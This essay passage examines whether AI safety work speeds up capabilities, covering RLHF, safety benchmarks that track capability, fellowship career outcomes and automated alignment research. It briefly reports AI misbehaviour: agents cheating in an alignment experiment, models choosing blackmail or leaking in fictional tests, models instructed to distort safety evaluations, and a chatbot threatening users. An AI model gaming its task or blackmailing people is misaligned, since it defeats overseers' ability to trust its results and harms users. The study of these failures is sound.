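In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. That November OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it also trained with RLHF. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January.

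In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) defended his work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), arguing that researchers can't make much progress on harder alignment problems until somebody has built the basic solution, and that more ambitious methods use many of the same parts. He also thought RLHF had made little commercial difference, because training a model on examples of good answers would have worked nearly as well, and companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once their products needed it. His "wild" guess was that his work at OpenAI had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

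A critic in the replies thought ChatGPT had advanced capabilities research as much as an extra $10 billion of investment would have, partly by starting a race between Google and Microsoft. The critic attributed at least half of that effect to RLHF. Christiano thought ChatGPT had impressed people mainly because it was free and easy to use, and because few of them had noticed how good language models had become.

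Christiano and the critic disagreed less than this suggests. The critic put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion would be an increase of 2% to 5%, which Christiano was willing to accept. Christiano estimated that releasing ChatGPT had brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks, while the critic estimated eight to 16 weeks. If RLHF was responsible for half of that effect, it brought advanced AI forward by four to eight weeks by the critic's estimate.

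The evidence that might settle the matter is poor. In early 2023 Microsoft released a Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, that insulted and threatened some users. The critic, guessing from outside the company, thought Microsoft had trained it without RLHF and that it showed how unsellable such a product would be. Another commenter blamed careless training, since the chatbot repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not. OpenAI had also released similar models with and without a reward model. Christiano had seen comparisons in which the reward model brought a real but modest improvement, though those models may have differed in other ways too.

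### What would have happened anyway

Another commenter argued that alignment researchers' work on RLHF either achieved nothing, because companies would have developed it without their help, or did harm by making AI more capable. Christiano replied that most research matters because it makes something happen sooner, and that people have to weigh the harm against the benefit instead of stopping once they find some harm.

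He is right about this, but the reply limits his defence. If RLHF would have arrived two years later anyway, alignment researchers gained at most two years to build on it. Christiano conceded that most of the follow-up research hadn't worked well with models as weak as GPT-3, and called this the objection he found most compelling. Researchers could have waited for other people to develop RLHF and worked on something else in the meantime.

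A broader defence is that companies will do some alignment work whatever safety researchers decide, because nobody will pay for an AI system that doesn't do what they ask. Christiano compared holding this work back to opposing improvements to the tax code so that people will hate taxes more. He also feared that if AI seemed useless for longer, people would underestimate it and then rush to catch up. One reader replied that it would be better not to rush at all, and doubted that more advanced AI would make alignment research easier.

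Christiano also estimated how much the whole field might speed up AI. He put the effect at less than 1% if a tenth of AI researchers worked on safety without worrying about helping capabilities. He thought adding the same number of people to capabilities research would speed up AI by perhaps only 3%, because computing power limits what extra researchers can do. Both figures are rough guesses, and a single influential technique could easily speed up AI more than the average piece of safety work does.

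### Safety scores that rise with capability

Safety researchers can also spend their time on problems that would shrink anyway as models improve. Companies can then present ordinary progress as progress on safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested how often safety benchmarks allow this.

Ren and colleagues combined the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and reading, into one capabilities score per model. They weighted the tests using principal component analysis, which finds the single score that captures as much of the variation between models as possible (about 71% here). Then they ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how well the rankings matched. A correlation of 100% means the same order, 0% means no relationship and −100% means the reverse order. They treated anything under 40%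 as low. The ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

| Benchmark | What earns a high safety score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages (used in research on supervising AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving good answers in conversation | 78.7% |
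| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding social stereotypes | 28.5% |
| TAP | Resisting automated attempts to get harmful answers | −42.8% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the answer a user prefers | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on around half of the benchmarks closely tracked capability. TruthfulQA was one of these, so a company that trains a larger model can expect a better score on it even if it does no safety research. But more capable models were more sycophantic and could answer more questions about weapons, so greater capability doesn't make a model safer overall.

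These correlations show that more capable models score higher on some safety tests, but not that research on those tests speeds up AI by making models more capable. In most cases the scores would have risen anyway, so the main harm is wasted work and false reassurance. Ren and colleagues advise researchers to choose problems that will remain, or get worse, as models grow.

Safety projects occasionally become tools for capabilities research. GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, was meant to help researchers learn to supervise AI systems that know more than people do. Scores on it had a 77.7% correlation with capability, and *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) used it as one of two measures of capability. Developers would have found other hard exams without GPQA, so it probably did little to speed up AI.

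### What newer studies have found

Ren and colleagues' warning about misleading benchmarks has held up better than any individual number in the table. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that benchmarks meant to measure the same aspect of safety often ranked models quite differently. BBQ-accuracy, often the only bias test that companies report for a new model, ranked models more like tests of reasoning than like other tests of bias. Ren and colleagues had criticised Google DeepMind for using part of the same benchmark as a safety measure.

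Small samples can produce strong correlations by chance. On R-Judge, which asks models to spot unsafe behaviour in records of what AI agents did, Wang and colleagues measured how often each model correctly recognised safe behaviour. This rate correlated at 0.85 with scores on a test of general knowledge across their first nine models, but at 0.16 across 20 models. The correlation also depends on the choice of metric, since R-Judge's main score correlated at 0.76 with the same test. That main score is easy to game, because a program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models.

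Studies of AI agents disagree about whether more capable models are safer. *LPS-Bench* (2026) reports that they generally behave more safely in long tasks, though not reliably. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes early evidence from several other benchmarks that more capable models are easier to attack or misbehave more on their own. Wang and colleagues found that models with more knowledge were more likely to choose blackmail or leaking in fictional scenarios.

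The disagreement makes sense if "safety" covers several properties. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks and found that a single underlying ability explained only 47% of the variation between models, while three explained 77%: strictness in refusing requests, truthfulness, and handling requests whose harm depends on context. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. A company could therefore raise its score on a refusal benchmark by making its model less useful, which is the opposite of the problem with TruthfulQA.

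### Where the fellows go

People can take skills from safety research into capabilities work even if the research itself is harmless. A fellow who learns to train and test language models has learned much of what an AI company needs from any researcher.

In 2024 MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 people, or 46%, replied. Of these, 49% worked or interned on alignment or control, and another 29% did alignment research independently. Only one person, or 1.4%, reported working on capabilities. Two more gave that answer too late to be included in the statistics, and counting them would raise the share to about 4%. Two of the three worked on pretraining at Anthropic, one of whom also worked on alignment, and the third was at an incubator for start-ups meant to improve AI safety.

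Clay reached a similar figure from a larger group. In a reply to a reader of *Where do AI safety fellows go?*, he estimated that about 30 of 647 alumni (4.5%) worked at frontier AI companies outside the safety teams. Some of them may work on security or policy, so fewer than 30 may do capabilities research. By his count, about 17 alumni worked in AI safety for each of these 30. MATS's later career data show a lower ratio, with about eight alumni in safety jobs for each one in capabilities.

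Even eight to one looks good given the sizes of the two fields. If 620 people do technical safety research and 10,000 do frontier capabilities research, one recruit enlarges safety by 0.16% and capabilities by 0.01%. A programme would have to send more than 16 people into capabilities for every one it sent into safety before capabilities grew by the larger percentage. The 10,000 is a guess, and equal percentage growth may not be good enough if safety is already behind. Someone who thinks most work on today's models just makes them easier to sell would also count many safety jobs as capabilities jobs.

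The absolute numbers are small too. MATS had about 446 alumni by January 2026, according to The Cognitive Revolution's podcast episode *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*. If 4.5% of them joined frontier companies outside the safety teams, that is about 20 people, compared with more than 11,000 employees at the four companies in Olson's tally. Some of the 20 would have joined without a fellowship, and the fellowship may have drawn other people away from such jobs, but nobody has measured either effect.

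Company-run fellowships are harder to judge. Anthropic hired many of its first fellows but hasn't said how many joined safety teams. One attendee of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security wrote that most safety fellowships act as internship programmes for the AI companies. The attendee didn't mind this but wanted the field to do more.

Averages also obscure the few people who have the largest effects. Christiano thinks that safety-minded people sped up AI mainly by helping to train large language models, especially GPT-3, and that they did so deliberately, not as a side effect of alignment research. One such person could easily speed up AI more than 20 former fellows. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), by a grantmaker who funds recruitment and training, acknowledges that such work can empower people who make things worse, and cites Sam Bankman-Fried's actions as an example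 of harm. It judges the overall effect very positive but does not answer most of the opposing arguments.

A new safety researcher probably speeds up AI less today than in 2018. Few people then believed in scaling up language models, and a handful of enthusiasts could change what a company did. Companies now have plenty of money and reasons to scale them up without encouragement from the safety field.

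### Whether safety teams make companies look responsible

A company can benefit from a safety team without using any of its research. Well-known safety researchers make their employer look responsible, which may help it win over regulators and hire engineers who would otherwise refuse. Ren and colleagues think companies are especially likely to exaggerate their progress on safety when they face public pressure or regulatory scrutiny. They add that people often accept research as safety work simply because a safety team published it.

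Companies can reach the frontier without this kind of legitimacy, since xAI trains frontier models with hardly any safety staff. The charge is probably stronger against Anthropic, whose reputation for caution attracts many of its employees. If its safety researchers left, Anthropic might find it harder to recruit, but it would also have fewer people who could object to a dangerous release.

People in the field have long argued about the value of such insiders. In an exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum, one person was "enormously glad" to have safety-conscious researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI. Agrippa agreed in *Agrippa's Shortform* that insiders seemed useful, but found it hard to imagine what a well-meaning researcher on the Manhattan Project could have done to reduce the risk of nuclear war. Some of the project's scientists did try, urging the US government in the Franck Report of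 June 1945 to demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited place before using it on a city, but the government rejected the idea.

Anthropic's first chatbot is a more encouraging example. Before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Anthropic had built a similar system and chosen to keep it for research. Christiano praised this decision, and he thought critics should object when a company creates hype to gain an advantage, not when safety research makes its products work better. But Anthropic's restraint could delay the race only until a rival released something similar, which OpenAI did within months.

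### A test for a project

A researcher can judge a project by how far it advances safety relative to how far it advances capabilities. Suppose it brings safety research forward by S days and dangerous systems forward by C days. Let X be the number of days of safety progress worth giving up to delay dangerous systems by one day. The project does more good than harm if

S − X × C > 0, or equivalently S / C > X

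X is about 1 if a delay is valuable only because safety researchers can use the time, and higher if governments also need the time to pass laws.

The ratio S / C shows whether a project is worth doing, but it is a bad way to choose between projects. Suppose one project brings safety forward by ten days and dangerous systems forward by one, while another brings safety forward by one day and has no effect on capabilities. The second project has an infinite ratio, but if X is 1, it gains one day while the first gains nine. Christiano made the same point against people who want safety researchers to avoid every side effect on capabilities.

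For RLHF, C is a few days by Christiano's guess about his own work, and four to eight weeks by the critic's figures for ChatGPT. If X is 1 and we use Christiano's guess, his work passes if it brought alignment research forward by more than a few days. That seems likely, since it gave researchers a working method to study and criticise. A gain of eight weeks is much less certain, because much of the follow-up research had to wait for better models. If X is 5 and we use the critic's figures, RLHF would need to have brought alignment research forward by 20 to 40 weeks, and it probably fails.

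Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' work on safety benchmarks is an easier case. They used a method from school exams that estimates how hard each question is and how well it separates strong candidates from weak ones. They chose each question based on a model's earlier answers, so they could estimate its score on several benchmarks from about ten questions. This cut the cost of testing by 97% to 99%. They also instructed models to be unusually cautious on some test questions, and caught at least 80% of these attempts to distort the results while wrongly flagging 10% of ordinary models.

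Other researchers had already used this method to shorten capability tests, so C is close to zero and the project passes for any reasonable X. S is probably small too, because another group was developing adaptive safety tests at the same time. The project has a far better ratio than RLHF, but if Christiano is right about the size of the side effects, RLHF may still have gained more days for safety.

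## What changes if AI does the research

Most arguments about recruiting assume that people do the research. At frontier AI companies, AI now writes most of the code and runs many of the experiments, so what a recruit adds depends more and more on what AI can't yet do.

### What the companies report

Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that its AI model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic accepts that this exaggerates the gain, since it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality. In a March poll of 130 of its research staff, the median respondent thought AI had multiplied their output by about four. Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that by September Claude "led" 26% of the company's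 AI research and development, on Anthropic's own measure.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 working days of AI agents' time for every day of human work. People still set the priorities, and they had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. OpenAI hopes to have a full automated researcher by March 2028.

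In an outside assessment, a small METR team spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The speedup estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and drops to 1.4 if it includes other companies' models. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the central claim.

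If the estimate is right, AI must have sped up the researchers themselves by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which labour and computing power matter equally for finding better algorithms:

speed of discovery = √(labour × computing power)

With computing power fixed, doubling the speed of algorithmic progress takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Cotra thinks algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast to account for METR's result. She raises the labour estimate to about ten times because faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, doubts that any amount of hiring could have sped up Anthropic's research this much. By comparison, the number of technical safety staff has been growing by 20% to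 30% a year.

### Two experiments on alignment

These gains are mostly in capabilities. The best evidence that AI can do alignment research comes from two studies by Anthropic and its fellows.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment on a small version of the problem of supervising AI systems more capable than people. A weak model trains a stronger one. The score is 0% if the strong model only matches the weak one and 100% if it reaches its own best possible performance. Two human researchers spent a week on this and scored 23%. Nine copies of Claude then worked for five more days, or 800 hours in total, and scored 97%, at a cost of about $18,000.

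The agents' best method also worked on new mathematics tasks (94%), but less well on coding (47%). It produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on one of its production models. Some agents also cheated. One ignored the weak teacher and told the strong model to pick whichever answer was most common.

The later study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), was much broader. Teams of five agents worked on ten faults, including deception, flattery and leaking private information. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it on a small model for about half an hour and shared the result with the others. A separate program scored the models, and the agents never saw the test questions.

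The agents reduced all ten faults, closing between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score. The improvements carried over to tests the agents hadn't worked on and to models up to 4.7 times larger. For seven of the faults, Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

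This comparison favours the agents because they could learn from about 150 attempts per fault, while the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result. Anthropic's summary of the study includes a chart in which the agents close 85% of the gap on deception and people close 20%, but the 20% is the average of six people's proposals. The agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one.

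Five agents running for 48 hours cost about $960 at the study's rate of $4 an hour per agent, not counting the chips for training, while one person's eight hours cost $1,200. The agents did no better when Chen and colleagues gave them a human idea to start from, so an experienced researcher's suggestions seem to add little on problems like these.

### If AI replaces people

If an AI agent can do everything a junior researcher can, the effective size of the field is the number of people plus the number of agents. If returns are logarithmic, a newcomer to a field of 620 people and 5,580 agents adds k/6,200, a tenth of the k/620 they would have added without the agents.

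Agents would also be much cheaper than human researchers. In the April experiment an agent cost about $22 an hour, including training runs, or $44,000 for a 2,000-hour working year. A donor could fund nine of them for the $400,000 a year that a non-profit research post might cost. Training juniors would make little sense, and the main constraint would be computing power instead of mentors.

The companies have a big advantage here. In OpenAI's research organisation, the top 10% of AI users each use more than $7,000 worth of AI a day, or $1.75 million over 250 working days. To match this, a non-profit would have to spend over four times as much on a researcher's AI use as on employing them.

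If AI does the research, the people who decide how a company uses its chips could do far more for alignment than another junior researcher, but they would have to do so deliberately. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons in August, the computing power used for one kind of Astra training fell by 59% in a week, but increased work on other models made up for about 85% of the drop.

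### If AI needs people to judge its work

AI could also make people more valuable, because when it speeds up one part of a job, the remaining work limits the pace. Suppose researchers spend 90% of a project on coding and experiments and 10% on choosing the question and judging the answer. If AI makes the coding and experiments ten times faster, the project takes 19% of the original time (0.9/10 + 0.1), so it goes about five times as fast. Even if the coding and experiments took no time, the project could go only ten times as fast, a limit known in computing as Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already run into this limit, because its engineers can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

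A hypothetical team has one reviewer who can check ten AI results a week, and a fifth of them turn out to be right and useful.

| AI results a week | Results checked | Useful results found | Gain from a second reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| 20 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| 100 | 10 | 2 | 2 |

When the team gets five results a week, it needs more AI, but once it gets 20 a week, it needs another reviewer. Going from 20 results to 100 doesn't help unless someone can tell which ones are worth checking. If 40% of the results a reviewer picks are useful, that reviewer is worth two ordinary ones. Someone who can turn a vague problem into one that a computer can score is worth even more. In the August study, for example, people chose the tests once, and a program then scored about 1,600 methods.

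None of this helps a human reviewer if AI can review equally well. Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026), in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, expect AI agents to do most of the checking when results arrive in bulk, as when one laboratory released more than 700 mathematics manuscripts in October. They still want a person involved, because a check covers only the exact thing it tested. For example, they refuted one reading of an ambiguous claim and proved the other, which leaves a person to decide which reading matters.

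AI seems to be worse at making research decisions than at carrying out experiments. *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) found that AI systems could recover the broad problem behind a human paper but matched few of the specific decisions about motivation and method. The decisions that differed weren't necessarily worse, though. *Early Discoveries of Algorithmist I* (2026) reports that agents designing algorithms combined known ideas well but often patched a flawed approach when they should have changed direction.

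The gap is closing, at least for ordinary decisions. Anthropic took 129 moments when its researchers had gone off course and asked Claude what to do next. Its best model in November 2025 made a better suggestion than the researcher 51% of the time, and its best model in April 2026 did so 64% of the time. When the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time. AI may therefore replace average judgement well before very good judgement.

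For now, AI seems to replace people who run experiments and to make people who decide which experiments to run more valuable. This is bad for junior researchers whose main skill is coding, and it strengthens employers' existing preference for senior staff. But senior researchers learned to judge experiments partly by running them, and it isn't clear how their successors will learn if AI agents do that work.

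### A plan or a hope?

Some people expect AI to solve much of the alignment problem. OpenAI points out that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated alignment researcher. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) that there is a real chance of automating alignment research safely. He thought people could start by automating experimental work, which is easier to check, and use the results to supervise AI on more conceptual questions.

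John Wentworth was much more pessimistic in *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025). He thought disaster would most likely come from AI producing a plausible but wrong solution that its developers didn't know enough to reject.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that a plan in which each generation of AI helps to show that the next is safe could fail even if no AI is trying to sabotage it. Many alignment questions have no clear test of success, and people's judgement about them is systematically flawed. An AI trained to satisfy human reviewers will tend to make the mistakes that those reviewers miss.

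They also worry about adding up evidence that comes from the same source. Suppose each of ten tests has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous fault. If the tests are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in ten million (0.2¹⁰). But if one AI designed all ten, and there is a 5% chance that it has a blind spot for this fault, the chance that they all miss it is at least 5%. Human researchers have shared blind spots too, but copies of one model probably share more of them.

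People can often check work that they couldn't have done themselves. Anthropic's researchers didn't think of the method that scored 97%, but they could try it on a production model and see that it didn't help. That check was possible because nothing terrible would happen if the method failed. Developers can't check a system powerful enough to cause a catastrophe by deploying it and waiting to see whether it misbehaves.

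So automated alignment is already workable for faults that people can measure, but it is still mostly a hope for the rest. Chen and colleagues seem to agree. They called an earlier version of their paper *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), then dropped "reliably" from the title and added "well-characterized". Bowkis and colleagues still want to pursue automation, and they call for research on how to train AI for tasks that people can't judge well, perhaps by breaking those tasks into parts that people can judge. A recruit who makes progress on this could make all the automated work more useful.

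### Whether alignment keeps pace

Automation helps only if it speeds up alignment enough relative to capabilities. Suppose that, without automation, dangerous systems would be five years away and alignment would take six years. If AI doubles the speed of both, dangerous systems arrive in two and a half years and alignment takes three, so alignment is six months late instead of a year. If AI doubles the speed of capabilities but makes alignment only 1.5 times as fast, alignment takes four years and is 18 months late. To finish in time, alignment would have to go 2.4 times as fast as it did without automation.

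There are good reasons to expect AI to speed up alignment research less than capabilities research. A capabilities researcher can usually measure success straight away, which makes the work easier to automate. Chen and colleagues note that some faults may appear only after an AI agent has worked for days, so agents couldn't test hundreds of fixes in half-hour runs. OpenAI admits that it "cannot assume" alignment and safety will keep pace. A company could compensate by giving alignment more of its computing power, but competition discourages this.

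### A doctorate or a job now

How long a recruit should train depends on how long human researchers will remain useful, and forecasts of that differ by more than a decade. Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030 (*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, 2026). The researcher Ege Erdil gave 2040 as his median date for full automation in a debate that Patel hosted (*AI researchers debate what we should do next*, 2026).

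Suppose someone who starts work now does one unit of useful research a year. If they take a five-year doctorate first, they do 0.4 units a year as a student and two a year afterwards. Either way, they add nothing once AI overtakes human researchers. The numbers are invented, and the table counts from the end of 2026.

| AI overtakes researchers at the end of | Total if they start now | Total if they take a doctorate |
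|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 2 | 0.8 |
| 2030 | 4 | 1.6 |
| 2034 | 8 | 8 |
| 2040 | 14 | 20 |

Someone who is sure that AI will arrive in 2028 should start now, and so should someone who is sure of 2030. Someone who thinks 2028 and 2040 are equally likely should expect 8 units from starting now and 10.4 from doing the doctorate first. The doctorate gives the higher figure because they would have many more years to use it if AI arrives in 2040.

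However, work done sooner is probably worth more, because fewer people are doing it. If the field grows by 21% a year and one more person's contribution shrinks in proportion, starting now is slightly better even for 2040, by 4.9 units to 4.6. If the doctorate triples a person's output instead of doubling it, the doctorate is better, by 6.3 units to 4.9. The choice therefore depends as much on the quality of the training as on the forecast.

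The value of training also depends on what it teaches. Five years of learning to run experiments could be almost worthless by 2031. Learning to choose problems and find mistakes in other people's work is likely to stay useful longer, and might become more valuable for a while after AI takes over the experiments.

Some career advice already reflects short timelines. In *The case for AGI by 2030* (2025), Todd argued that computing power and the AI research workforce can't keep growing at their current rates much beyond 2030, so AI will either reach AGI by around then or start to improve more slowly. He concluded that the next few years are unusually important. Nicholas Carlini's refusal to commit to Anthropic for more than a year follows similar reasoning.

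A student who can't decide could apply for jobs, fellowships and doctorates at the same time. A doctorate is much less risky if the supervisor lets them work on alignment from the first year and the university lets them take leave if a good job comes up. An experienced engineer or scientist has an easier decision because they have done most of their training and would mainly lose time by waiting.
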